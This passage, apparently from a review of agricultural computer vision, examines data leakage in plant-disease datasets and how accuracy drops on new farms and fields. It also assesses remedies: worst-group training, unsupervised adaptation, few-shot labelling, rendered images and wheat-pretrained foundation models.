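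Audits have found many such copies. *CropCop* (2026) reports 8,672 duplicate relationships among 117,546 plant-health images, including 3,233 between images that earlier splits had placed in different subsets. In *Crop Yield Prediction for Punjab, Pakistan*, Asif, Asif and colleagues (2026) planned to test a maize classifier on a separate set of 4,188 photos, but found that most were PlantVillage images it had trained on. After they removed the near-duplicates, the classifier recognized 96.4% of 336 unseen diseased leaves as diseased. That is a good result, but separating diseased leaves from healthy ones is easier than identifying the disease. The figure also covers only diseased leaves, so it does not measure false alarms, and a classifier that called every leaf diseased would have scored 100%.

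The same team measured leakage more cleanly in a table of crop yields. The table had 414 rows but only 46 independent observations, because a faulty merge had made each one appear nine times. With a random split, a model reached an R² of 0.994, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. When the team held out whole years, the R² fell to −0.20.

Leakage can occur even when training and test photos don't look alike. Some disease datasets pair each photo with readings from environmental sensors, which can identify the session. In one of these datasets, a random split put 95.9% of the test samples in sessions that also appeared in training, according to *Environmental sensor readings in two crop disease image datasets identify the session* (2026). The time of capture alone was enough to match the score that an earlier study had reported for a model using the sensor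 data.

The best measurement of the inflation for disease photos comes from Japan. *Evaluation and Investigation of an Automatic Plant Disease Diagnosis System* (Shibuya, 2022) used 221,842 leaf photos of four crops from 24 prefectures. The labels are unusually reliable because experts infected the plants and grew them in isolation. Shibuya tested the same networks on unused photos from the training farms and on photos from other farms. Macro F1 averages the F1 scores of all classes with equal weight, so rare diseases count as much as common ones.

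| Crop | Accuracy, same farms | Accuracy, other farms | Macro F1, same farms | Macro F1, other farms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strawberry | 99.6 | 88.3 | 99.5 | 87.6 |
| Tomato | 99.1 | 84.1 | 99.0 | 65.2 |
| Eggplant | 98.9 | 81.6 | 98.9 | 76.3 |
| Cucumber | 98.8 | 61.7 | 98.2 | 45.3 |

The same-farm test overestimated accuracy on new farms by 11 to 37 points. Not all of this gap comes from near-copies, because even a new plant on a familiar farm shares its cultivar, light and camera with the training photos. Photos from the other farms may also have been harder to classify, but Shibuya did not test this. Wayama, Sasaki and colleagues (2024) likewise concluded, from 334,000 pest photos taken at 27 farms, that test images should not come from fields used in training. The wheat competitions took a similar approach by splitting their data by session.

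### What models reach on field photos

PlantDoc is the usual field test for models trained on PlantVillage. Singh, Jain and colleagues built *PlantDoc* (2019) by downloading about 20,900 images from web searches and keeping 2,598, which cover 13 crops and 27 classes. They are not plant pathologists and warn that some labels may be wrong. *Description-Guided CLIP Adaptation with Local Evidence Calibration for Few-Shot Plant Disease Recognition* (2026) found identical images under different labels within PlantDoc, so even a perfect model could not score 100%. It found no images shared with PlantVillage, so near-copies do not inflate scores when a model is trained on one dataset and tested on the other.

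*Multi-Crop Leaf Disease Recognition* (Nalwanga, Bunda and colleagues, 2026) trained the same network on PlantVillage, on PlantDoc, and on a pool of six datasets. It used macro F1 to score how well the network named the disease.

| Training photos | Tested on PlantVillage | Tested on PlantDoc |
|---|---|---|
| PlantVillage | 99.1 | 12.9 |
| PlantDoc | 34.1 | 58.1 |
| All six datasets | 98.9 | 39.6 |

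The PlantVillage network lost 86.2 points on PlantDoc. As in the wheat study, a network trained on the target dataset can serve as a control. That network scored 58.1 on PlantDoc, so 41.0 points of the loss reflect harder photos and doubtful labels, and the remaining 45.2 reflect unfamiliar photos. The split is again close to half and half, but the PlantDoc network had only about a twentieth as many training photos. With more, it would probably have scored higher, and unfamiliar photos would then account for more of the loss. The PlantVillage network could seldom identify even the crop, an easier task on which its F1 was 24.

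Nalwanga and colleagues present the rise from 12.9 to 39.6 with pooled training data as a recovery. But the pool included PlantDoc's own training photos, and a network trained on those alone scored 58.1. PlantDoc photos make up only 1.5% of the pool, so the other photos may have outweighed them in training.

The six datasets and the pooled network's scores on each are below. The test photos are a random fifth of each dataset.

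| Dataset | Source of photos | Images | Crops | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlantVillage | United States | 54,306 | 14 | 98.9 |
| Makerere AI Lab | Uganda | 46,156 | 3 | 55.4 |
| Nelson Mandela African Institute | Tanzania | 34,345 | 2 | 63.1 |
| CCMT | Ghana | 24,881 | 4 | 55.9 |
| PSFD-Musa | India | 5,170 | 1 | 99.6 |
| PlantDoc | web searches | 2,569 | 13 | 39.6 |

(Nalwanga and colleagues list India as PlantDoc's origin. Singh's team works there, but the photos could come from anywhere, so a drop on PlantDoc is not evidence about India.)

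Even on familiar sources, the network scored between 40 and 63 on four of the five datasets added to PlantVillage. The best recent figures are somewhat higher. *A100* (2026), a model pretrained on agricultural images, reached 64.89% accuracy on PlantDoc and 99.96% on PlantVillage after training on each. In 2019, Singh and colleagues reached 29.73% on whole PlantDoc photos. They reached 70.53% on leaves cropped from the photos, but there were more than three leaves per photo, so leaves from the same photo may have been in both the training and test sets. In the same study, networks trained on PlantVillage before the cropped leaves scored 15 to 21 points higher than networks not trained on PlantVillage.

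Accuracy scores near 99% on field photos may be inflated. Global Plant Council's *How 9000 photos built the foundation for AI-driven crop disease detection* (2026) reports more than 99% accuracy on a Sri Lankan tomato dataset, which augmentation had enlarged from 890 photos to 8,934 images. If the developers split the images after augmentation, nearly every test image would have an altered copy in the training set. Results on farmers' own photos are more modest. In Hagbe, Gounou and Zimé's *Safety-Aware Cascaded Inference for Crop Damage Assessment with Controlled Error Trade-offs* (2026), a standard classifier reached an F1 of 0.777 for drought and weed damage on smartphone pictures of Kenyan maize. The study excluded disease, along with other classes that had too few photos or looked too similar.

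### Is it the photographic setting?

Networks can use a photo's setting as a shortcut, but removing the visible background helps little. When Shibuya trained a separate network to cut out the leaves, macro F1 on other farms changed by −2.6 to +2.8 points. Cropping each photo to the central leaf, to correct for camera distance, added 1.2 points for strawberry and 2.6 for cucumber. Shibuya concludes that many small causes add up. One network that Singh and colleagues trained on PlantVillage scored 15% on whole PlantDoc photos and 20% on cropped leaves.

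The setting also includes the light, the camera and the look of the local cultivar, which remain after the background is removed. These matter most when a disease appears in only a few fields, because the network can learn the look of the field instead of the disease. *Robust Plant Disease Diagnosis with Few Target-Domain Samples* (Nogami, Kagiwada and Iyatomi, 2025) reports a network's score for each disease on unfamiliar fields. Shibuya, who used largely the same photos, lists how many fields supplied the training photos of each disease. Combining the two lists gives a pattern across 24 crop-disease pairs.

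| Fields in training | Crop-disease pairs | Average F1 on other fields |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 46 |
| 2 | 5 | 55 |
| 3 | 6 | 62 |
| 4 or 5 | 7 | 77 |

The number of photos matters less than the number of fields they come from. Cucumber mosaic had 26,861 training photos from one field and scored 58.9, while tomato powdery mildew had 4,490 from five fields and scored 95.4. The groups are small, and some diseases are easier to recognize than others. Powdery mildew, which forms a conspicuous white coating, accounts for three of the seven pairs in the last row, but the other four still average 71.

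### Is it the stage of the disease?

PlantVillage photos mostly show well-developed symptoms, but farmers benefit most from early diagnosis, when the signs are faint. Field plants may also have several diseases at once, which a single label per photo cannot record. Craze, Pillay and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning Diagnostics of Gray Leaf Spot in Maize*, had to identify gray leaf spot in photos that also showed other maize diseases.

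The evidence that symptoms contribute to the drop is mostly indirect. Within PlantVillage, the remaining errors of Molhi and colleagues' network were largely between tomato diseases that look alike, such as early blight and target spot. In Nogami and colleagues' test, scores on unfamiliar fields ranged from 95.4 for tomato powdery mildew to 1.7 for cucumber bacterial spot. The drop therefore varied widely by disease, but the fields also differed from disease to disease. Shibuya's photos include early infections, and the networks scored about 99% on the training farms. This suggests that networks can learn faint symptoms when the training set contains them, although near-copies among the photos also raised those scores.

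A cleaner test would be to train a model on photos from early in the season and test it on later photos of the same plots. The robot images in *Fusing Perceptual Vision Experts with Multimodal LLMs for Explainable Plant Disease Diagnosis* (2026) allow this because they come in separate early and late sets.

Some datasets also deliberately leave out the hardest cases. For the field dataset in *AgroVisNet* (2026), which covers radish, potato and pointed gourd, agronomists reviewed every image and discarded those they disagreed about. This makes the labels more reliable, but a model will score higher on the remaining photos than on a farm, where it also has to classify ambiguous leaves.

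### Is it the proportions of each disease?

A change in the proportions of the diseases cannot explain most of the drop by itself. Overall accuracy is the average of the network's accuracy on each disease, weighted by the number of photos of that disease. If the network still recognized about 98% of the photos of every cucumber disease, as it nearly did on the training farms, no mixture of those diseases could lower its overall accuracy to 61.7%, so the photos of each disease must have changed too.

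Differences in disease proportions between training and test photos can still make the errors worse when the photos are ambiguous. In Nogami and colleagues' cucumber data, mosaic made up 27% of the training photos and 9% of the test photos, while bacterial spot made up 4% and 15%. Suppose a blurred leaf looks three times as typical of bacterial spot as of mosaic. Mosaic was about six times as common in training, so a network that had learned those proportions would favour mosaic by about two to one. Bacterial spot was 1.6 times as common as mosaic in the test fields, so it would be the better answer by almost five to one. Nobody has measured how many of the network's mistakes arose this way.

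The proportion of diseased leaves also determines how far a farmer can trust a classifier's alarms. About 70% of the maize leaves in PlantVillage are diseased. Suppose a classifier recognizes 90% of diseased leaves and wrongly flags 5% of healthy ones. On a set with PlantVillage's proportions, 98% of its alarms would be correct, but only 27% would be correct in a field where 2% of the leaves are diseased, even if it recognized the leaves there equally well.

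## What reduces the drop in a new environment?

The most dependable way to reduce the drop in crop studies so far is to label a few images from the new field and train the detector further on them. In a 2026 study of weed detection, 25 labelled image tiles raised a detector's mAP@50 in a new field from 57.8 to 80.0, compared with 76.8 for a detector trained on that field alone. Two methods that used only unlabelled images from the new field lowered the score. But when the two fields were swapped, 25 labelled tiles barely helped. On wheat, a training method meant to improve performance in the worst environment did no better than ordinary training.

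### Training for the worst environment

Ordinary training minimizes the average error, so it can produce a detector that does well in the large sessions and badly in a small one. Group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO, minimizes the error of the worst environment instead:

min_θ max_g L_g(θ)

Here θ stands for the network's adjustable numbers, *g* for an environment, and L_g for the average loss (the error score that training reduces) on the training images from that environment. Suppose one detector has losses of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.9 in three equally large sessions, and another has 0.5, 0.6 and 0.6. Ordinary training would select the first, whose average loss is 0.50 against 0.57. Group DRO would select the second, because its highest loss is 0.6, compared with 0.9 for the first.

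*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) turned this aim into a procedure that takes little longer than ordinary training. Every environment starts with the same weight. At each step, the procedure computes the loss on an image and multiplies the weight of that image's environment by e^(η × loss), where η is a step size. It then rescales the weights to sum to 1 and scales the network's update on that image by the environment's weight. With η = 1 and one image from each of the three sessions, losses of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.9 would turn three equal weights into 0.26, 0.26 and 0.48. In practice η is closer to 0.01, so the sessions with the highest losses gain weight slowly.

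The procedure fails if the network memorizes its training images, as large networks can, because the training loss is then near zero in every environment and there is no worst one to improve. Sagawa and colleagues therefore stopped training early or penalized large values of θ. One of their tests had a problem similar to the grey and black sheets in the plant disease photos. They pasted pictures of birds onto backgrounds so that waterbirds usually appeared on water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land. Each combination of bird and background formed a group. Ordinary training gave an average accuracy of 97.0% but only 63.7% on the worst group. Group DRO raised the worst group to 91.4% and lowered the average to 93.5%. A simpler method, drawing training images equally often from each group, achieved most of this gain, with 88.0% on the worst group.

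All of those groups were in the training data. A detector with a low loss in every training environment will also have a low loss on any mixture of them, as long as it hasn't memorized the images. But a field in Arizona is not a mixture of European wheat sessions, so the worst-case guarantee doesn't cover it.

Researchers tried group DRO on the WILDS wheat data, treating each of the 18 European sessions as a group. The table gives detection accuracy, averaged over three training runs.

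| Test images | Ordinary training | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|
| European sessions used in training | 77.1% | 76.2% |
| Japan, China, Sudan | 68.6% | 66.2% |
| Australia, US, Mexico, Canada | 51.2% | 47.9% |

Group DRO's 3.3-point loss in the last row is about two standard errors, so it may have done no real harm, but it did not help. The comparison slightly favoured ordinary training, because group DRO reused settings chosen for that method. Group DRO did better than ordinary training on only one of the ten WILDS datasets, a collection of online comments whose test groups also appear in the training data.

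Poor photographs may be part of the reason. David and colleagues blamed low image resolution for the low scores on one of the French training sessions, and no training method can recover detail that the camera did not record. Group DRO would keep adding weight to such a session and take it from sessions the detector could still learn from.

### Using unlabelled images from the new field

A breeder can photograph a new field long before anyone draws bounding boxes on the images. Unsupervised domain adaptation trains a model on these unlabelled images together with labelled images from earlier fields. The two main approaches are adversarial alignment and self-training.

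Adversarial alignment trains the early layers of a network to produce similar features for images from the old field and the new one. Features are the numbers that the later layers use to find objects. The researcher adds a small classifier and trains it to predict from the features which field an image came from. The correction signal from this classifier changes sign before it reaches the early layers, so they learn features that make the fields hard to tell apart. If the features end up alike, later layers trained on the old field should also work on the new one.

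Alignment can also make a model worse. Suppose 80% of the image tiles in the old field contain weeds but only 20% of those in the new field do. If alignment gives the features exactly the same distribution in both fields, a classifier that classifies every old tile correctly will predict weeds in 80% of the new tiles. It will therefore misclassify at least 60% of the new tiles.

In self-training, which the wheat competition teams used under the name pseudo-labelling, a detector trains on labels it has generated. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2021) tested two versions on wheat in *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation*. They had collected 59,439 unlabelled wheat images, about nine times the number of labelled ones, and tested the methods using the 8,997 from the Australian and North American test sessions. Pseudo-Label relabels images in every training batch. Noisy Student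 trains a teacher model to completion, uses it to label the images, trains a student model on those labels, and repeats the cycle.

| Training method | European sessions | Australia and North America |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77.8% | 50.5% ± 1.7 |
| Pseudo-Label | 75.2% | 42.7% ± 4.8 |
| Noisy Student | 78.8% | 49.3% ± 3.7 |

(The scores for ordinary training differ a little from the earlier ones because they come from new training runs.)

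Neither method helped, and Pseudo-Label lost almost 8 points, perhaps because the detector's own labels contain many errors. At about 51% accuracy, nearly a third of its boxes may be false, and it may miss nearly a third of the heads. Training on those labels trains it to treat real heads as background and other patches as heads. Keeping only the most confident boxes removes some of the false ones but leaves more real heads marked as background. With Pseudo-Label, these mistakes immediately affect the next batch of labels, and Sagawa and colleagues suspect that the frequent relabelling caused the loss.

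The study did not test adversarial alignment on wheat. On microscope slides from a hospital absent from training, adversarial alignment scored 68.4% at recognizing tumours, compared with 82.0% for ordinary training with the same augmentation. Noisy Student scored 86.7% on the same slides, so self-training can work on some shifts. On wheat, the study ran Noisy Student without its usual data augmentation, because cropping an image can remove labelled heads. The competition teams did much better with pseudo-labels, but they also used heavy augmentation and combined several models.

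A simpler approach is to correct the images. *Improving Wheat Head Detection* (2022) shifts the colours of each photograph halfway towards the training set's average colour distribution, then increases local contrast. On a scale from 0 to 255, the average red value was 27 higher in the test images than in the training images before this step, and 12 higher after it. A single YOLOv5 detector that was trained this way and also pseudo-labelled the test images reached a session-averaged accuracy of 0.715 on the evaluation server of the 2021 wheat competition, compared with 0.700 for the winning ensemble.

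The colour correction accounts for 1.7 points, because the same detector trained on uncorrected images scored 0.698. The 0.715 came from testing on uncorrected images, and correcting the test images as well lowered the score to 0.709, so the improvement may not have come from making the new fields look like the old ones. The paper gives one score for each combination, so differences this small could be noise.

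### From cotton to soybean and back

In *On the Transferability of Agricultural Weed Detection Under Cross-Field Distribution Shift*, Prabhakar, Tenali and colleagues (2026) compared adaptation with labelling, using four datasets of weed photographs. Two contain drone images of weedy soybean and cotton fields in the same part of Mississippi, taken from a height of 25 feet (7.6 metres). The team cut these images into tiles of 640 by 640 pixels, giving 1,628 soybean tiles and 5,706 cotton tiles. The other two are CoFly-WeedDB, with 207 images from a low-flying drone, and CottonWeedDet12, with 5,648 photographs taken at ground level.

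The detector was again a Faster R-CNN pretrained on everyday photographs. Prabhakar and colleagues trained it on one dataset and tested it unchanged on another. They then adapted it to the new dataset using either adversarial alignment or self-distillation, a form of self-training in which the teacher is a running average of the student's recent versions. Both methods trained the detector for a further 10,000 steps on labelled images from the old field and unlabelled images from the new one.

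For few-shot fine-tuning, they instead continued training the original detector for 1,500 steps on 5, 10 or 25 labelled tiles from the new field. They repeated this with four or five random draws of tiles for each tile count. The table gives mAP@50 with soybean and cotton as the new field. "All" means every labelled training tile from the new field, and the last column is for a detector whose only weed training images came from the new field.

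| Trained on → tested on | Unadapted | Self-distillation | Alignment | 5 tiles | 10 tiles | 25 tiles | All | New field alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton → soybean | 57.8 | 50.3 | 42.8 | 66.7 | 70.8 | 80.0 | 84.9 | 76.8 |
| CottonWeedDet12 → soybean | 6.0 | 9.6 | 6.5 | 40.9 | 56.8 | 65.4 | 84.9 | 76.8 |
| CoFly → soybean | 4.1 | 16.7 | failed | 37.2 | 49.5 | 62.9 | 75.4 | 76.8 |
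| Soybean → cotton | 7.5 | 8.2 | 7.4 | 8.8 | 8.2 | 9.4 | 35.1 | 37.4 |
| CottonWeedDet12 → cotton | 1.5 | 3.9 | 2.5 | 2.4 | 3.2 | 3.3 | 43.2 | 37.4 |
| CoFly → cotton | 1.3 | 1.6 | 0.7 | 3.0 | 4.1 | 8.1 | 41.3 | 37.4 |

The detector trained on cotton scored higher on soybean (57.8) than on cotton (37.4) because the soybean weeds were easier to detect. A detector trained on soybean scored 76.8 on the same soybean test images, so the cotton detector's drop in the new field was 19 points, which comparing its own two scores would not show.

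Adaptation lowered the cotton detector's score on soybean by 7.5 points with self-distillation and by 15 with alignment. If anything, these results overstate how well adaptation works. Prabhakar and colleagues kept the version of each adapted detector, among those saved during training, that scored best on labelled validation images from the new field. Someone with only unlabelled images could not do this. They chose the unadapted detector using images from the old field, so it did not have this advantage.

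Adaptation worked better in some other cases. When CottonWeedDet12 was the new dataset, self-distillation raised the score from 31.8 to 42.3 for the cotton detector and from 18.8 to 36.9 for the soybean detector, but it lowered the CoFly detector's score from 14.3 to 6.3. A detector trained on CottonWeedDet12 itself reached 94.5, more than twice either improved score. Alignment never raised a score by more than about one point in the five comparisons that ran to completion. Prabhakar and colleagues used the default settings of an existing adaptation toolkit and say that more tuning might improve the results. They also argue that agronomists, the likely users, need a method that works without such tuning.

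Five labelled tiles were enough to beat every adapted detector on soybean, but the result depended heavily on which five were used. This matters because a farmer would have only one set of tiles. For the CoFly detector, the standard deviation across draws was 15.3 points with five tiles and 2.6 with 25.

The detector that scored 80.0 going from cotton to soybean had already trained on thousands of labelled cotton tiles with similar weeds, seen from the same height, so its score doesn't show that 25 tiles can replace a whole dataset. Detectors that started from CoFly or CottonWeedDet12 scored only 62.9 and 65.4 with the same number of soybean tiles. The study didn't test a detector trained on everyday photographs and then directly on 25 soybean tiles, so it's unclear how much any of the weed datasets contributed to the few-shot scores. The fine-tuned detectors, like the adapted ones, were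 chosen using labelled validation images, so they used more than 25 labelled images in total.

With cotton as the new field, every detector scored below 10 after fine-tuning on 25 tiles and between 35 and 43 after training on all the cotton tiles. Cotton was hard even with full supervision, and 25 tiles are a smaller share of its dataset (0.4%, compared with 1.5% for soybean). Prabhakar and colleagues tested nothing between 25 tiles and the full set, so fine-tuning on cotton could start to help at 100 labeled tiles or at 2,000. This matters because users don't know in advance whether a new field will behave like the soybean or the cotton.

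The labelled tiles and the test tiles also came from the same survey of the same field. This suits someone who wants a weed map of that field now, but the study did not test whether the fine-tuned detector still works there a year later.

### Rendered plants with real camera faults

Computer graphics can supply labelled images without anyone drawing boxes. Kamangir and colleagues, whose hold-out tests showed how badly cowpea detectors transfer between sites, also rendered 1,000 images each for flowers and pods, with growth stages matched to those in the field. They used Helios, an open-source program that builds three-dimensional plants from adjustable rules and simulates how light reflects off them into a camera. Helios gives every flower and pod its own number, so it can label each image exactly.

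Rendered images lack the flaws of real photographs, such as noise, poor exposure and white balance, and detail lost to compression. Kamangir and colleagues therefore applied random changes in exposure, contrast, colour, noise, sharpness and compression to their rendered images. They chose the strength of these changes by searching for the settings that made the rendered images most similar to real photographs.

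The team measured similarity with the Wasserstein distance, the average amount by which values in one set have to move to turn it into another. If three rendered images have brightness values of 50, 60 and 70, and three photographs have 80, 90 and 100, the distance is 30. They combined such distances for brightness, contrast, sharpness, colour saturation and noise with distances between the features that a pretrained vision network extracts from the images. The search adjusted one kind of image change at a time and kept the best setting before moving to the next. It needed real photographs but no labels, and it reduced the combined distance by about a quarter. Simulating file compression gave the largest single improvement.

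The search used ordinary 8-bit images and high-dynamic-range images, which keep the full range of light the renderer calculated. An 8-bit image loses detail in its brightest and darkest parts, and changing the exposure later can't restore it. The table shows mAP@50 at Kearney for detectors trained on a few labelled Kearney images, alone or with high-dynamic-range rendered images. The detectors saw no other real cowpea photographs. Standard deviations, where the paper gives them, are over ten random choices of the real images.

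| Labelled Kearney images | Flowers, real only | Flowers, real and rendered | Pods, real only | Pods, real and rendered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.0 ± 10.3 | 29.5 ± 3.9 | 8.9 ± 8.0 | 35.4 ± 2.8 |
| 10 | 42.9 | 56.4 ± 5.8 | 33.1 | 47.9 ± 1.4 |

(The paper also gives 36.1 for pods with ten real images and rendered ones, apparently from a different variant.)

Rendered images alone gave at most 22.8 for flowers at Kearney, so they could not replace real ones. They helped most with pods, which are harder to detect. When combined with a single real image, they also made the result depend much less on which real image was used.

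Trained on the rendered images and five labelled images from Kearney, the flower detector scored 51.8. Kamangir and colleagues describe this as matching the real-data baseline, which is the 51.7 scored at Kearney by a detector trained on real photographs from Davis, the other site. Five local images and the rendered ones therefore gave about the same score as the labelled Davis photographs, of which there were probably several hundred. Both scores were still about 25 points below the 76.3 of a detector trained and tested on all four environments, where the test conditions were familiar.

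The comparison also leaves out fine-tuning a Davis-trained detector on the five Kearney images, as in the weed study. Most breeders who already had such a detector would try this first. If it scored 60, for example, the rendered images would be worth the effort only if adding them raised the score further.

Rendered images helped less in a new year. The best flower detector using rendered images and ten labelled images from 2022 scored 60.5, while one trained on real photographs from 2023 scored 64.5. For pods, the scores were 35.2 and 50.2. The rendered-image scores are probably slightly too high, because each is the best of six kinds of rendered training data compared on the same test images.

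For flowers, rendering settings fitted for realism beat hand-picked ones at every number of real images, but for pods the difference was within the noise. Fitting brought the 8-bit images about a quarter closer to real photographs by the team's measure, but the detection score with rendered images alone stayed at about 9. The high-dynamic-range images trained better detectors than the 8-bit ones, even though they remained further from the photographs.

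Ranario, Mayanja and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Plant Phenotyping in Weedy Environments using Multi-Modal Imagery*, used the same program to separate cowpeas from weeds pixel by pixel. They trained on 1,128 rendered images and up to 15 real ones, and compared three ways of mixing them:

- adding the real images to the pool
- putting at least one real image in every training batch
- training on rendered images first and then fine-tuning on the real ones

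When every training batch included a real image alongside rendered ones, two to four real images were enough to beat a model trained on 15 real images alone at recognizing cowpea, and six to eight were enough for weeds. Combining all 15 real images with the rendered ones improved the overlap score by up to 17% for cowpea and 22% for weeds, compared with the real images alone. Rendering more than about 1,000 images brought no further gain.

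All the real images in this study came from one breeding trial, where a rover took them under a canopy with its own lamps, so the study did not test a new environment. The test set had ten images. The study supports the cowpea result that adding rendered images helps when there are few real ones, but it can't show how much of a drop between sites they would recover.

### What local labels cost

None of these studies reports the hours or money spent on labeling, but the number of boxes gives a rough idea. The cowpea photographs show about 7 flowers each, so five of them need about 35 boxes. The wheat images average 42 heads each, so 25 of them need more than 1,000 boxes. In the densest Australian session, with 123 heads per image, 25 images need about 3,000. If each box takes ten seconds, these jobs take about 6 minutes, 3 hours and 8.5 hours. "Few-shot" labeling can therefore take anywhere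 from a few minutes to a full working day, depending on the crop.

An existing detector can propose boxes for people to correct, which made labelling the wheat dataset four times as fast. This is a good use for a detector whose accuracy has dropped in a new field, although its proposals will need more correction there. Weed labels still need a specialist who can tell the weed species from the crop, and Sagawa and colleagues note that boxes around wheat heads depend on the person drawing them.

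Fine-tuning can require more labelled images than those used for training. Ranario and colleagues trained on 15 labelled images and used ten more to choose the best model. Prabhakar and colleagues used a whole labelled validation set from the new field. A breeder with only 25 labelled images would have to hold some back to choose a model, or fix the length of training in advance.

Someone also has to find images worth labelling. A full drone photograph in the weed study could be cut into 48 whole tiles, but the soybean dataset contains fewer than three per photograph on average. If the team kept mainly the tiles that showed weeds, a user would have to search the photographs for such tiles before drawing any bounding boxes.

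Few-shot labelling has to be repeated in every new environment. The CIMMYT wheat trials covered 426 locations in eight years. Labelling 25 images at each location, on a single date, would take about 450,000 boxes, compared with 275,187 in the whole 2021 wheat dataset. A programme of that size could not treat every site as a separate few-shot problem. It would do better to add each site's labels to a shared training set and label more images only at sites where the detector does badly.

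## Do broadly pretrained models close the gap?

Pretraining on large image collections raises accuracy on crop tasks, but there is little evidence that it shrinks the drop in accuracy in a new environment. FoMo4Wheat, a model pretrained on 2.5 million wheat images, beat a general vision model on all ten tasks its developers tried. In its clearest test on new sites, it led by 2 points at one site and by less than 1 at the other. On satellite images of tropical islands, models kept about 55% to 65% of their scores on an island absent from training, whether they were pretrained or trained from scratch. Vision-language models, which answer written questions about an image, scored far below a small network trained on ten labelled photos per class.

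### Learning from photographs without labels

In self-supervised pretraining, a network learns from a task made from the images themselves, so nobody has to label them. *FoMo4Wheat* (Han, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) adapted the training method of DINOv2, a general vision model pretrained on 142 million varied images.

The recipe uses two copies of one network, a teacher and a student. Each step makes two altered versions of one photograph, for example with different framing and colours. The teacher processes one version whole, and the student processes the other with some patches hidden. Training adjusts the student to match the teacher's summary of the whole image, which favours features that survive a change of light or framing. It also adjusts the student to match the teacher's output for each hidden patch, which favours local detail such as the edge of a leaf. The teacher's weights slowly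 follow the student's, as in the self-distillation tried on weeds.

Han and colleagues then froze the pretrained network and trained only a small adapter and an output stage for each task on labelled images. They did the same with DINOv2, so any difference in score comes from the pretraining.

The wheat images come from breeding and experimental fields at 30 sites in ten countries and include more than 2,000 genotypes. They are less varied than these totals suggest. Han and colleagues cut them from larger photographs, about 486,000 according to the sum of their site list. About 80% of the cut images came from China, and a third of the total came from one station, Yangling.

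### FoMo4Wheat on ten tasks

The table compares the largest version of each model, which has 1.1 billion parameters. The drone task has two rows because its test images come from two sites.

| Task | Measure | DINOv2 | FoMo4Wheat | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheat growth stage | mean average precision | 95.6 | 96.8 | same collection as training |
| Wheat disease | mean average precision | 92.9 | 96.5 | same collections as training |
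| Wheat heads, from the ground | mAP@50 | 73.4 | 74.0 | mostly new countries |
| Wheat heads, from a drone at Nanchong | mAP@50 | 78.2 | 80.2 | site absent from pretraining |
| Wheat heads, from a drone at Yangling | mAP@50 | 55.4 | 56.0 | site used in pretraining |
| Wheat leaf count | R² × 100 | 88 | 89 | same collection as training |
| Rice leaf count | R² × 100 | 90 | 91 | same collection as training |
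| Wheat heads, stems and leaves, pixel by pixel | mIoU | 70.6 | 76.5 | same collection as training |
| Rice organs, pixel by pixel | mIoU | 70.0 | 74.5 | same collection as training |
| Crop type, pixel by pixel | mIoU | 78.4 | 90.7 | same collection as training |
| Crops and weeds, pixel by pixel | mIoU | 64.5 | 70.0 | same collection as training |

The large margins are all in pixel labelling, and some are on crops that were not in FoMo4Wheat's pretraining data. The score for wheat stems, the hardest class in the wheat organ dataset, rose from 37.5 to 52.7. Wheat pretraining also helped more when labels were scarce. With 80 labelled disease photos instead of 320, FoMo4Wheat's lead over DINOv2 grew from under 4 points to 10 (88.9 against 78.8).

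Nearly all of these tests use data from the same distribution the output stage was trained on. The wheat organ images, for example, come from the dataset on which Segformer lost 13 points when Wang and colleagues held out Queensland. Han and colleagues did not run a similar test, so nobody knows how much of that drop pretraining on wheat would have prevented.

### The tests on new sites

The two wheat head tasks are the exceptions. For the ground photos, Han and colleagues used the 2021 competition's data, whose labelled training images are European. About 60% of its test images come from Kansas, Arizona, Mexico and Sudan, none of which is on the list of pretraining sites. FoMo4Wheat led DINOv2 by 0.6 points. Its lead might have been larger in some of those places, but the paper gives no scores by country or session.

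The drone test applied detectors trained on the ground photos to drone images from Nanchong and Yangling, without further training. Neither backbone had been pretrained on images from Nanchong, but a third of FoMo4Wheat's pretraining images came from Yangling. FoMo4Wheat's lead was smaller at Yangling (0.6 points) than at Nanchong (2.0), the opposite of what we would expect if pretraining on a site made a detector more accurate there. The middle-sized models showed the same pattern (2.8 against 5.5). The evidence is thin, with 100 small images from one site and 120 from the other. The Yangling images were also coarser, at 1.2 mm of ground per pixel instead of 0.6 mm.

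FoMo4Wheat scored 24 points lower at Yangling than at Nanchong, and DINOv2 scored 23 points lower. Wheat pretraining therefore did not visibly make the detector more robust to coarser images, which also greatly reduced performance in the maize flights.

Model size mattered more than wheat pretraining in the drone test. At Nanchong, the largest version of either backbone scored 8.3 points higher than the smallest (about 80 million parameters), while wheat pretraining added 2.0 points at the largest size. Wheat pretraining mattered more for wheat organs, where it added almost 6 points and the larger DINOv2 scored only 1.5 points higher than the smallest.

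Other work suggests that a frozen general backbone limits how well a model can perform in new fields. *Towards Robust Deep Learning-based Rumex Obtusifolius Detection from Drone Images* (2026) tested detection of broad-leaved dock, a pasture weed, in new drone flights. With DINOv3, DINOv2's successor, frozen, F1 levelled off at about 0.5 to 0.6 however large the model was, mainly because the detector missed many weeds. Adapting the backbone by training small matrices added to its weights raised average recall above 0.8. In *DINOv3 Visual Representations for Blueberry Perception Toward Robotic Harvesting* (2026), larger frozen backbones steadily improved pixel labelling of berries, but detection of whole fruit clusters stayed extremely poor at every size.

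### Marking one wheat head

Some recent detectors need no training on the user's crop. The user marks one example of the object, and the detector looks for others like it. Ubbens, Stavness and their co-authors think one marked example might be enough for a whole trial because its images look so alike, even though that sameness makes a conventionally trained model fail elsewhere.

Ubbens and colleagues tried T-Rex2, a detector of this type, on one photograph from each of four sessions of the wheat dataset, clicking on a single head in each photograph. The boxes looked sensible, with few false alarms or duplicates even where heads overlapped, but the detector missed some heads in every photograph and most of the heads in the first.

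The paper judged the boxes by eye and calculated no score, so the result can't be compared with the trained detectors' scores of 51% and 70%. It also used a marked head in every image, so the more useful claim, that one mark is enough for a whole trial, remains untested. Testing it would take little work because the wheat dataset already has boxes for every head. Someone could mark one head per session, run the detector on the rest of the session and calculate its detection accuracy.

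### Asking a vision-language model

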